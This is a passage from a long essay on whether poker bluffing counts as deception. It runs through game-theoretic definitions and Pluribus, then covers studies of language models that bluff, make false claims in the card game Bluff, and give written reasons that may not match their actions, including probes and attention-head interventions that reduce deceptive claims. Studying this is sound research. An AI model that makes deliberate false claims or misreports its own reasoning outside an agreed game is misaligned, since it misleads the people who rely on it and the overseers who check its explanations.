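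Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London, quoted in the same article, argues that the people who give a system its goals are part of the system too. Brown and Sandholm did not choose any of Pluribus's individual bluffs, but they knew that a good strategy would include some. Facebook AI wrote in its announcement of Pluribus that success at poker requires bluffing. Pluribus's builders therefore expected it to mislead its opponents at times, whether or not it could intend to.

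## Can a player be deceived by a strategy it already knows?

Most definitions of deception require somebody to end up with a false belief, and game theorists object that an equilibrium bluff need not produce one. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, Anna bets every king and a third of her jacks. Ben has the queen and knows her strategy. When she bets, he correctly gives the jack a probability of 1/4, so it is hard to see what she has deceived him about.

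Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, accept this reasoning and write that nobody can deceive a player who perfectly understands the opponent's strategy. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, argues instead that deception is compatible with equilibrium. He quotes the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who call false beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis".

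### Twelve hands with a queen

In 12 hands where Ben has the queen, Anna has the jack in six and the king in six, on average. She bets all six kings and two of the jacks, and checks the other four jacks. After each of the eight bets, Ben thinks there is a 25% chance she has the jack, and after each of the four checks he is certain she does. Over the 12 hands, these probabilities average to the 50% he started with, as they must.

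On the two hands when Anna bets a jack, however, the probability Ben gives to her actual card falls from 50% to 25%. On the other ten hands, it rises to 75% when she bets a king and to 100% when she checks a jack. The average over all 12 hands rises from 50% to 75%. Anna's actions therefore inform Ben on average, but mislead him on two of the 12 hands.

The objection is right that Ben's method of forming beliefs contains no error, but a correct method can still move him away from the truth on a particular hand. Sobel makes this point about a receiver who is not deceived "on average" but still makes worse decisions in some cases because of what the sender does. The receiver knows this will happen and can prevent it only by ignoring the sender altogether.

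Ben could call Anna's bets with every queen. This wouldn't reduce his average winnings against her current strategy. But if she noticed, she could stop bluffing and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

Someone can be moved away from the truth without being deceived. Even a good medical test gives some healthy patients a positive result. A doctor who knows the error rate is still right to consider those patients more likely to be ill, but nobody has deceived the doctor. A definition of deception that covers bluffs therefore has to distinguish them from honest errors like this one.

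### Moving the receiver away from the truth

The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that applies even to bacteria, which have no intentions. For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if its systematic use benefits the sender and harms the receiver. He measures both the benefit and the harm against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth.

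When Ben has the queen, Anna's bet with the jack meets all these conditions. It lowers the probability that she has the jack from 1/2 to 1/4. Ben folds two thirds of the time, so the bet breaks even on average, whereas she would lose two chips if he knew she had the jack. Her bet with the king is not misinformation, because it raises the probability that she has the king.

Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is one that misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they reject his tests for both conditions. They use a shell game to criticize his test for misinformation. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so Skyrms's test counts the increase in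 its probability as misinformation, even though you have only ruled out a false possibility.

Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They leave open how to measure accuracy, because philosophers have not settled on one measure. In Kuhn poker the choice of measure makes no difference, because Ben has only two cards to consider. Whenever the true one becomes less likely, the false one becomes more likely, so accuracy falls on every measure.

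Fallis and Lewis object that Skyrms's test of benefit can count accidents as deception. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, and the sender would earn 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But another signal, which misleads nobody, would earn 12, so a sender who uses the misleading one may be making a mistake. Fallis and Lewis look for a reason that the misleading signal persists, such as that it is part of an equilibrium or earns more than the sender's average.

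Betting a jack earns Anna exactly as much as checking it once Ben's possible kings are included, so she has no incentive to bluff more often. Fallis and Lewis count one equilibrium signal as deceptive even though it also earns no more than the alternative. They also consider the worry that the players could have reached an equilibrium without misleading signals. Anna has an equilibrium strategy without bluffs, in which she checks every card. Ben's only equilibrium strategy includes bluffs, so his bluffs are harder to dismiss as accidents.

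This test also suits programs that learn by counterfactual regret minimization. The method favours actions that earn more than the current strategy, much as evolution does in the models that Fallis and Lewis use. This process can explain why a bluff survives, whether or not the program intends anything by it.

Other accounts in this tradition fit poker less well. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a use of a signal is deceptive if making that use more common would undermine the signal. Anna's jack bet counts as deceptive, because Ben would call every time if she bluffed more. But if she currently bets only half her kings and a sixth of her jacks, her king bets also count as deceptive, because Ben would always fold if she bet more of them. Martínez objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that accounts like Skyrms's classify some perfectly cooperative signals as deceptive. This matters less for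 heads-up poker, which is zero-sum.

### Comparing with what the sender could have done

Sobel doesn't ask whether a message moves the receiver away from their starting belief. He compares the belief it produces with the beliefs that other available messages would have produced. If μ(·|*m*) is the receiver's belief after message *m*, then *m* is deceptive in state θ if there is another message *n* such that

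μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*)ρ

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, μ(·|*n*) gives θ some probability, and ρ gives it none. In other words, the belief after *m* is a mixture of the belief after *n* and a belief that is completely wrong. With only two possible states, this means that *n* would have left the receiver with a higher probability for the true one.

If Anna had checked her jack, Ben would have been certain that she had it. After she bets, he thinks she has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4. This is a mixture of the true belief he would have held after a check and a false belief that she has the king. The true belief has weight 1/4, so the bet is deceptive with *p* = 1/4. Betting a king is not deceptive, because Ben would have ruled out the king if she had checked.

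Sobel's definition and the accuracy test give the same result for most moves in Kuhn poker. The table covers hands in which Ben has the queen. α is again how often Anna bets with a jack, and she bets with a king three times as often.

| Anna's move | Ben's probability for her actual card | Less accurate than before? | Deceptive for Sobel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets a jack, α = 1/3 | 50% → 25% | Yes | Yes |
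| Bets a king, α = 1/3 | 50% → 75% | No | No |
| Checks a king, α = 1/6 | 50% → 38% | Yes | Yes |
| Checks a king, α = 0 | 50% → 50% | No | Yes |

The two tests give different results in the last row, where Anna checks every card. Ben's equilibrium strategy is still to call a bet with a third of his queens, which makes sense only if a bet would make him think a king 75% likely. When Anna holds a king, betting would therefore have brought him closer to the truth, so her check is deceptive by Sobel's definition.

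Sobel considered using the starting belief as the baseline but rejected it, partly because a message could then count as deceptive even when the receiver ignores all messages. Under the baseline he chose instead, withholding information counts as deception whenever the sender could have revealed more. That doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of deception in poker, where nobody expects players to reveal their cards, and the accuracy test is better at distinguishing a bluff from a poker face.

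Neither account allows for the receiver having private information. When Anna bets with the jack, she doesn't know whether Ben has the queen or the king, and if he has the king, he can tell that she is bluffing. Averaged over those two cards, her bet raises the probability he gives to her actual card from 50% to 62.5%. The bluff misleads him only if he has the queen, which is also the only case where it can win the pot.

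### Signals that everyone expects to be dishonest

Mimicry can pass the accuracy test in equilibrium, although biologists often describe it as deception. Zack Davis's essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* gives a version of the usual example. A firefly enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. At first only mates flash, so when a predator imitates them, the firefly becomes certain it has found a mate. Once fireflies have adapted to predators that always flash, a flash indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then doubles the probability that the firefly correctly assigns to a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3.

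Davis asks whether the predator's flash still deceives fireflies that already account for the chance of a predator. In 2019, Fallis and Lewis concluded that it doesn't, because the flash then rules out only the possibility that the area is empty. They called it sneaky rather than deceptive. They later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* proposes a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

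Davis is less interested in the word than in the difference between the two senders, since only the predator profits from the firefly's error. He describes an explanation by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, in which a signal gets its meaning from the cases where sender and receiver have a common interest. Fireflies and their mates both gain from finding each other, so the flash means that a mate is present, and a predator's flash is false. This explanation doesn't carry over to heads-up poker, because the players never have a common interest in revealing their hands that could make a bet mean "I have a strong hand".

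The firefly problem carries over to poker. In von Neumann's model, Anna always bets with a number above 7/9 or below 1/9, so when she bets, Ben can rule out only the numbers in between. If she bets with 0.05, the probability density Ben assigns to 0.05 triples. By the reasoning that Fallis and Lewis applied to fireflies, the bluff does not mislead him. It isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition either, because Ben would have ruled out 0.05 if she had checked. Sobel notes that bluffs, as he defines them, don't arise in two-player zero-sum games when the equilibrium involves no randomizing.

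But Ben only needs to know whether Anna's number is higher than his, not exactly what it is. If his number is 0.5, he starts with a 50% chance of being ahead, and her bet lowers this to 33%, although he is actually ahead. A check would have raised it to 58%. On the question of who is ahead, her bet is therefore misleading by the accuracy test and deceptive by Sobel's definition. The bluffs in the two games work the same way, so it would be odd to call only the bluff in Kuhn's game deceptive because his deck has fewer cards.

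A comment on Davis's essay makes a similar point with a search for a lost object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is north and a lying witness says it is south, the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability of south rises to 2/3, so the searcher walks in the wrong direction. The searcher is better informed by a measure that uses only the probability of the true state, but not by the Brier score, which also penalizes concentrating probability on a single false state. The sensible test of whether a bluff deceives is whether it misleads the opponent about what their decision depends on.

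### Knowing only the average

So far Ben has known exactly how often Anna bets each card. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, points out that this assumption leaves a lot of real deception unexplained. If two opponents have fully opposed interests and one makes a claim that doesn't itself affect the payoffs, in equilibrium the other must ignore it. Bets can inform because they put chips at risk. Yet before D-Day the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans overdefended Calais.

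Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, models players who group situations together and learn only how others behave on average in each group. If *P*(*s*) is how often situation *s* comes up, the player expects the same rate of betting everywhere in the group:

expected rate = Σ *P*(*s*) × (actual rate in *s*) / Σ *P*(*s*)

Suppose Anna bets with every king and no other card, so she bets a third of the time overall. If Ben knows only this average, he thinks she bets a third of the time with every card. He learns nothing from her bet, so he calls with every queen and loses two chips each time. The average is correct, but he doesn't know which cards she bets. Anna exploits that ignorance without changing his beliefs about her card.

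Ettinger and Jehiel define deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and then exploiting those inferences. Sobel describes one of their examples, in which Anna and Ben play the same zero-sum game twice. The table shows what Anna wins each time.

| Anna's action | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |

Anna is equally likely to be a simple player or a sophisticated one. In the equilibrium, the simple player chooses Up in both rounds, while the sophisticated one chooses Up and then Down. Ben knows that the simple player always chooses Up and that the sophisticated one chooses it half the time, but he doesn't know that the sophisticated one always starts with Up. When he sees Up in the first round, he calculates the probability that Anna is simple as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The correct probability is still 1/2, because both kinds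 of player start with Up.

Ben therefore thinks Anna will choose Up again with probability 5/6, and plays Right. The true probability is 1/2, so he loses an average of 5 points in the second round, when he would have lost 2.5 by playing Left. The sophisticated Anna wins 7. Unlike Kuhn's Ben, he has made an error that doesn't average out, and she has gained by causing it. Without learning anything about her, he could have limited her to an average of about 3.9 points by playing Left with probability 4/9 in each round.

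Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested whether people reason this coarsely. In each of 20 periods, a sender told a receiver about the state of the world, and the receiver acted and then learned whether the sender had lied. One period, the key period, counted for more than the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, while the human senders wanted receivers to make wrong decisions. The published version (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) reports that about a quarter of the time, human senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This earned more than the other strategies observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie weren't cautious in the key period. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely.

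### What the professionals knew

The professionals who faced Libratus and Pluribus were much closer to these coarse reasoners than to Kuhn's Ben. They had to infer each program's strategy from the hands they played, and because there were too many situations to learn one by one, they had to group similar ones and judge by the average.

But Jehiel's equilibrium describes players whose averages have become correct through long experience. The professionals may not have reached that point in a few weeks of play, and Libratus was changing its responses overnight. They may also have read the programs' bets by human standards. Fallis and Lewis discuss a proposal by Gregory McWhirter that fits this second possibility better. In it, the receiver knows only how the average sender behaves, and an unusual sender benefits from the difference. Pluribus's frequent donk bets could have misled its opponents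 in this way.

The deceiver in Ettinger and Jehiel's model knows how the other player reasons and exploits it. Libratus and Pluribus don't fit that description, because neither was designed to exploit its opponents.

Linus Loeliger might have folded his pair of kings even if he had known Pluribus's strategy, because calling would only have broken even against bluffs at the equilibrium rate. If Pluribus was bluffing more often than Loeliger thought, he also lost chips by not knowing its strategy. The published hands don't show which was the case.

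## Do language models bluff at poker, and do they do so on purpose?

Pluribus could not explain to Linus Loeliger or anyone else why it bet its ace-high hand, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their bets. They learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing, including poker books and forums, and a researcher can ask one to write down its reasoning before it bets. If the model writes that it has a weak hand and wants its opponent to fold, and then bets, it seems to supply the intention that was so hard to find in Pluribus.

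This evidence is reliable only to the extent that what a model writes reflects why it made the bet. The model's skill also matters, because a model that misreads its cards can bet a weak hand without meaning to bluff.

### How well language models play

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) matched eight older models against programs built for poker. Each pair played 50 deals and then replayed them with the seats swapped, for 100 games in all. The table gives the total chips that five of the models lost to two programs based on counterfactual regret minimization: CFR+, a faster version of the original algorithm, and DeepCFR, which uses neural networks.

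| Model | Leduc hold'em, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −25 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −8 | −117 |

The other three models also lost to both programs. Some of the larger models did better against programs trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, won 60.5 chips from a deep Q-network in Leduc hold'em.

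*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) puts newer models through a harder test. Each model plays 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI and must give its reasoning for every action. The benchmark uses AIVAT to adjust the scores for luck. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 194 ± 41 mbb/game over 150,000 hands.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used this opponent to test whether written guidance from poker experts would help. The results are in mbb/game.

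| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

All three models lost with and without guidance. Li and colleagues seem too harsh in calling unaided play by language models catastrophic. Without help, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both lost less than Slumbot had lost to the same opponent, and they would have lost 750 mbb/game by folding every hand. The three GPT results are too close to rank with any confidence, so they don't clearly show progress between versions. GPT-5.3 lost 160 ± 30 and GPT-5.4 lost 178 ± 37.

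As with earlier programs, these losses don't show how exploitable the models are, because GTO Wizard AI may leave many of their weaknesses unpunished.

Before each decision in PokerSkill, a conventional program sorts the situation by the player's hand, the public cards and the betting so far, then shows the model only the advice that applies. The full set of advice covers about 60 betting sequences and includes tables of how often to play each starting hand and guidance on which hands to bluff with on the river. The program also removes actions it classifies as unsuitable.

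Some of the improvement may therefore come from mistakes the models could no longer make. A guided model that bluffs on the river may also be following an expert's advice instead of finding the bluff itself. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are each a little over twice their combined error. The improvement for Opus 4.7 is only 1.2 times its combined error, so it could be luck.

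Other contests have pitted language models against each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a heads-up no-limit tournament on a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, with a final leaderboard due on February 4. Big Al's *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (2026) quotes the title of an interview by the poker professional Liv Boeree, which puts the contest at 900,000 hands. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking, but it appeared before the poker leaderboard, so it doesn't report who won at poker.

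Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables and rated GPT-5.2 highest. A model can win the most in contests like these by exploiting the weakest players at the table, so the results don't show how close any model is to good play.

### What 100 hands can show

The standard error of an average win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of hands:

standard error = σ / √n

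where σ is the standard deviation of a single hand and *n* is the number of hands. GPT-5.5's margin of ±21 comes from a test of about 5,000 hands. With 100 hands, it would be √(5,000/100), or about seven times, as wide:

21 × √50 ≈ 150 mbb/game

A result of −57 ± 150 would fit a player who loses heavily, one who breaks even, or one who beats GTO Wizard AI by a professional's usual margin. The range is this wide even after AIVAT has removed much of the luck. Pluribus's unadjusted results had a standard error of 88 mbb/game over 10,000 hands, which would be 880 over 100 hands, more than a heads-up player loses by folding every hand.

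Dai and colleagues' 100-game matches have the same problem. In limit hold'em, the standard deviation of one hand's result is about five big blinds, or ten chips at their stakes, so a total over 100 hands has a standard error of about 100 chips. o4-mini won 111 chips from one reinforcement learning program and lost 105 to another, and both results could easily be luck. Swapping seats removes some of this noise, but their results table has no error bars to show how much.

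The result is clearer when the matches are pooled. The eight models lost an average of 156 chips to DeepCFR, with a standard error of about 35 chips if the matches are independent. As a group, they clearly lost, at a rate similar to folding every hand, but the order in which they finished means very little.

A hundred hands are still enough to measure habits that come up often. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models played 30 sessions of 100 hands at six-seat tables. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to put chips in the pot in about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models did so in 18% to 23%. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8.1%. These rates varied little between 100-hand blocks, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 2.8 percentage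 points respectively.

Chip gains were much less stable. Gemini gained an average of 163 chips when it won a hand at a mixed table, with a standard deviation of 109 between blocks. Rong and colleagues counted how often models entered pots and raised before the flop, without accounting for the cards they held. They did not measure bluffing, so a model with a high score may be bluffing often or just overrating its hands.

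### Counting bluffs

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to measure bluffing directly in *Poker Arena*. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 15,730 chips ahead (95% confidence interval 6,720 to 26,351) and was the only model with a clear profit, while Kimi K2 was the only one with a clear loss.

Singla and colleagues counted a bet or raise after the flop as a bluff if the player's equity (its chance of winning the pot) was below 35%. They counted the bluff as intentional if a second language model judged that the player's written reasoning showed awareness that the hand was weak.

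The 35% limit works better with two players than with more. When three players remain in a hand, their average equity is 33%, so an average hand falls below the limit. If the equity calculation used the opponents' actual cards, which the player couldn't see, a bet with a pair of kings would count as a bluff whenever an opponent held aces.

Grok 4 received the highest bluffing score, 0.83 out of 1, but the score is based on only six bluffs, about one in 18 of its bets and raises after the flop. Opponents folded to four of the six, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%. Singla and colleagues have full confidence in a score only when it is based on at least 20 bluffs.

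The score is a weighted sum:

0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × board + 0.15 × (0.5 × weak calls / bluffs)

"Board" is the share of bluffs made when the public cards favoured a bluff. "Weak calls" is the share of the player's calls with less than 35% equity, and "bluffs" is the share of its bets and raises that were bluffs. Because "bluffs" is in the denominator, a model can improve that part of its score by bluffing less. For Grok, that part contributed 0.143 of the 0.83.

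Singla and colleagues say the model that judged intent came from a family that was not competing, but they name it as GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players. A judge may rate reasoning more favorably when it resembles its own. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro entered 14.8% of hands overall, but a table of results by seat shows it entering at least 26% from every position.

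Even a perfect judge could have determined only whether the player knew its hand was weak. Knowing this is different from betting to make a better hand fold, and both are different from wanting the opponent to believe something false. For example, a player who needs one more spade for a flush knows the hand is weak, but may bet mainly to build a bigger pot in case the spade arrives.

### When the words and the cards disagree

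*Poker Arena* presents one of Grok's hands as an example of deliberate bluffing. Grok held A♥ 8♣ on a flop of 2♦ 10♦ 3♠, described its hand as "air" (poker slang for nothing), and bet 40 chips. DeepSeek V3.1 called with K♣ J♣. The turn was the 2♣, and Grok bet 105 more because it thought this cautious opponent would fold to repeated bets. DeepSeek took the large bet as a sign of strength and folded.

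Grok's reasons describe a bluff, but it had the better hand. Its ace beat DeepSeek's king, and only the six remaining kings and jacks, out of 44 unseen cards, could have changed that on the river. That gave Grok 86% equity against DeepSeek's actual cards, well above the 35% limit. DeepSeek was also right to fold, though it didn't know that it had only a 14% chance of winning. It needed a 29% chance to justify calling 105 chips for a pot of 260.

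Li and colleagues describe a more extreme case from the tests against GTO Wizard AI. Claude Opus 4.6 held 4♥ 7♠ with 5♥ 4♣ 3♥ 4♠ 3♠ on the table, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air with no pair". It actually had a full house of three fours and two threes, though Li and colleagues call it three fours, overlooking the pair of threes on the table. If a model bets because of such a mistake, it is trying to bluff with a hand that almost nothing beats.

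The opposite also happens. In an example from Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B had a three and a ten, wrote that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised. Anyone who saw only the cards and the raise would call it a bluff. A judge who was asked whether the model knew its hand was weak would call the bluff intentional, although the model's stated plan was to fold.

Singla and colleagues misread one of Kimi K2's hands. They criticize the model for claiming a flush when it held J♥ Q♥ and the table showed 4♥ 2♥ 9♦ 6♥, saying it needed one more heart. But two hearts in the hand and three on the table make five, so Kimi had a flush and correctly bet it for value. The researchers also count its mention of the A♥ and K♥ as a hallucination because neither card was visible. Kimi mentioned them because an opponent might hold one, which was a reasonable concern.

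These cases separate misrepresenting a hand from intending to, which usually go together in a bluff. The actual cards determine whether a bet misrepresents the hand, but the player's purpose depends on what it believes its cards are. To call a model's bet a deliberate bluff, a researcher has to check both, and also check that the model's action matched its stated plan.

### Finding the sentence that commits a model to a lie

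A poker bet is not an explicit claim, so a researcher has to infer what the player meant it to convey. In the card game Bluff, a player puts cards face down and explicitly claims that they are all of a certain rank, and the opponent can accept the claim or challenge it. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used a two-player version to look for the moment when a model becomes likely to make a false claim. The instructions did not tell the models to deceive.

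The researchers tested four small open models, which write out their reasoning before they act. They sampled several responses from the same game situation and kept one that ended in a true claim and one that ended in a false claim. Then they cut the reasoning off after one sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how many endings contained a false claim. They repeated this after other sentences to track how the probability of a false claim changed during the reasoning.

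Suppose that 10 of 50 endings are false when the model continues from sentence 20, and 30 of 50 when it continues from sentence 21. Adding sentence 21 has raised the rate of false endings from 20% to 60%. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise of more than 30 percentage points a commitment juncture. With 50 endings per sentence, a 30-point rise is about three standard errors, so chance would seldom produce it.

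| Model | False claims in Bluff with a juncture | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 39% | 73% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 44% | 67% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 55% |

When there was a juncture, it usually came in the second half of the reasoning. But most false claims had none, perhaps because the probability rose in smaller steps or was high from the start.

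People could often recognize the junctures. Merrill and Srivastava showed each of 100 examples, drawn from Bluff and four other settings, to five online workers. A majority of the workers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the text stopped just before the critical sentence, and in 79% when it included that sentence.

The study doesn't show how often the models lie, because Merrill and Srivastava deliberately collected equal numbers of true and false claims. They also acknowledge that their labels record only whether a claim was false, not whether the model meant to deceive. A model that misread its hand, as Opus 4.6 did in poker, would receive the same label as one that lied on purpose. The workers' judgements provide some evidence of intent, since many of the critical sentences evidently read like decisions to deceive, but 100 examples can't establish intent across the whole collection.

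Larger models may reason differently, and bluffing in this game is simpler than in poker. A player in Bluff can see whether their own claim is true, whereas a poker player has to judge whether their hand is weak compared with hands they can't see, and then decide how much to bet.

### What the written reasons prove

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and everything it has written so far affects what it writes next. Merrill and Srivastava's method measures this effect. If holding one sentence fixed raises the rate of false claims from 20% to 60%, that sentence influenced the outcome rather than just describing a decision already made. This is better evidence than any judge's reading of the text, but it doesn't prove that the model acted for the reason stated in the sentence, because the wording could affect later text in some other way.

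The reasons that models gave in *Poker Arena* are weaker evidence. Singla and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of analysis with each action, but five of the seven models, including Grok, also had a separate reasoning stage before they answered. The explanation that the judge read may therefore summarize that earlier reasoning, or it may be a plausible account of a choice the model had already made. The models had no obvious motive to hide their aims, though, since they were told that opponents could not see what they wrote.

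Models can also learn to explain bets without learning to choose them. Dai and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 examples of expert play. In each example, a CFR+ program chose the action, and a language model then wrote a professional-sounding explanation for the chosen action, citing factors such as pot odds and the opponent's range. After this training and a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model sounded more expert in its reasoning but still couldn't play competitively. Its successor, ToolPoker, gets its actions from an external poker solver and writes the explanation itself.

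A judge that rewards fluent explanations could easily mistake them for strategic understanding. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 explanations from each of five models on three qualities, using a scale from 0 to 2. Average scores for consistency between reasons and actions ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, so the models mostly did what their reasoning recommended. Scores for factual accuracy varied much more, from 0.18 to 1.73 in Leduc hold'em.

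As a check, the judge scored 20 professional-style explanations and gave them full marks for all three qualities. This shows that it can recognize good reasoning, but not that it would notice a polished argument for a bad bet. GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the five models it scored.

Changing the situation would be a better test of purpose than reading more explanations. Nobody could run Ward and colleagues' test of intention on Pluribus during a match, but a researcher can run it on a language model just by adding to the instructions that the opponent will give up the pot anyway, then checking whether the model still bets its weak hand. A model that said it was betting to make the opponent fold, but still bet after being told this, would have either given a false account of itself or misunderstood its own plan.

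### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it processes text. They train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. If a probe can recover the probabilities of an opponent's cards, the activations contain information about those cards, whatever text the model produces.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies this method to 2,000 games of a generalized version of Kuhn poker. It uses probes to try to recover the opponent's hidden card and strategy from the model's activations, and also asks the model about both. Comparing the results can show whether the activations contain information that the model doesn't report. The paper's subtitle attributes the models' difficulties to "Broken Links Between Observations, Beliefs, and Actions".

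*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) looks for two kinds of information in a transformer, the type of network that language models use. One is the rank of the player's hand, which depends only on visible cards. The other is equity, which also depends on what the opponent might hold. Two-layer probes were more accurate than simpler linear ones.

The network may store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the more powerful probe may be doing part of the calculation itself. The risk that the probe is doing the calculation is greatest in very small games. In ordinary Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen and sees a bet can work out the odds that the opponent has the king from those two facts and the opponent's betting habits. A probe that finds the queen and the bet in the activations could learn to calculate those odds even if the model never did.

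Finding a belief doesn't show that the model uses it to choose a bet, either. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Merrill and Srivastava did this with false claims in Bluff. They identified a small set of attention heads, components that control which earlier words a model draws on, and replaced their activity with activity recorded during honest reasoning. Depending on the model, this made the sentence that committed it to deceiving 45% to 75% less probable. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads had much less effect.

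The same heads also mattered in the four other settings, which included selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. In the smallest model, a brief adjustment to these heads reduced the average rate of deception across all five settings from 63% to 52%. Some of what drives false claims in Bluff therefore seems to drive other kinds of misleading behaviour too. It is unclear whether poker bluffs depend on the same components, since a model that bluffs at poker makes no false claim and may only be following advice from the poker books it learned from.

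## Does it matter that the rules allow bluffing?

Even if a bluff deceives the player who folds to it, it may not wrong that player. Ben knows when he sits down that Anna may bet weak hands, he is free not to play, and he may bluff her too. According to the argument from consent, he has no more complaint about her bluff than a boxer has about a punch. The argument shows only that bluffing is fair, so bluffing may still be deception.

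Some Kantian philosophers doubt that anyone can consent to deception, because people have to know what they are agreeing to. If Anna told Ben which of her bets were bluffs, she could no longer deceive him. Kuhn poker suggests that Ben can still consent, because he can agree to play a game in which a quarter of her bets are bluffs without knowing which ones.

Consent may not be necessary. Suppose Ben announces before the first hand that nobody has his permission to bluff him, and the other players laugh and deal him in. Few people would say the others now have to stop bluffing. A better explanation than consent is that Ben knowingly took a risk, and that it would be unfair to make everyone else change their game for him. The professionals who played Libratus and Pluribus also took such a risk. They knew that they were playing against a program and that good players bluff, and they could not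 lose any money of their own.

### From the card table to business

In 1968, Albert Carr extended the argument to business in the *Harvard Business Review*. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, quotes Carr's claim that an executive who never bluffs "is ignoring opportunities permitted under the rules". For Carr, bluffing includes making false statements, hiding relevant facts and exaggerating, and the rules are simply the law. In one of his examples, a sales representative donates to a political candidate he doesn't support because a client who accounts for almost half his sales supports that candidate.

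Kirkpatrick objects that legal acts can be immoral, and that business is not a game because a good deal benefits both sides. Heads-up poker has no shared benefit for a bluff to destroy. Although Kirkpatrick condemns a wealthy buyer who falsely claims to have made their highest offer, he does allow a buyer to give a false answer when a seller bluffs to find out the most they would pay.

Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, denies that people in business have consented to lies. He argues that if they had tacitly agreed to them, saying so aloud should change nothing, but if both sides opened a negotiation by announcing that they might lie, their words would lose most of their meaning. A sign saying "players may bluff" would change nothing in a card room, because Anna's bet puts chips at risk and Ben has to respond to it whether or not he trusts her. However, Sherwood's argument fails as a general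 proof that nobody can consent to lies, because some party games require everyone to lie and still work well after somebody has read out the rules.

It is less clear that people in business have consented to bluffing. Sherwood cites an experiment by Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker in which 96 business students played buyers of a car part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. This shows that lying was common, but not that the suppliers had agreed to it. People can also choose not to play poker, but most have to buy things and earn a living.

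Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, proposes a more modest rule. He imagines a seller who says $90,000 is the lowest price he will accept for a house, although he would take $80,000. Carson thinks this is usually permissible if the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer is misstating their position too, and usually wrong otherwise. Under this rule, whether a bluff is permissible depends on what each side can expect of the other, not on whether the activity is called a game.

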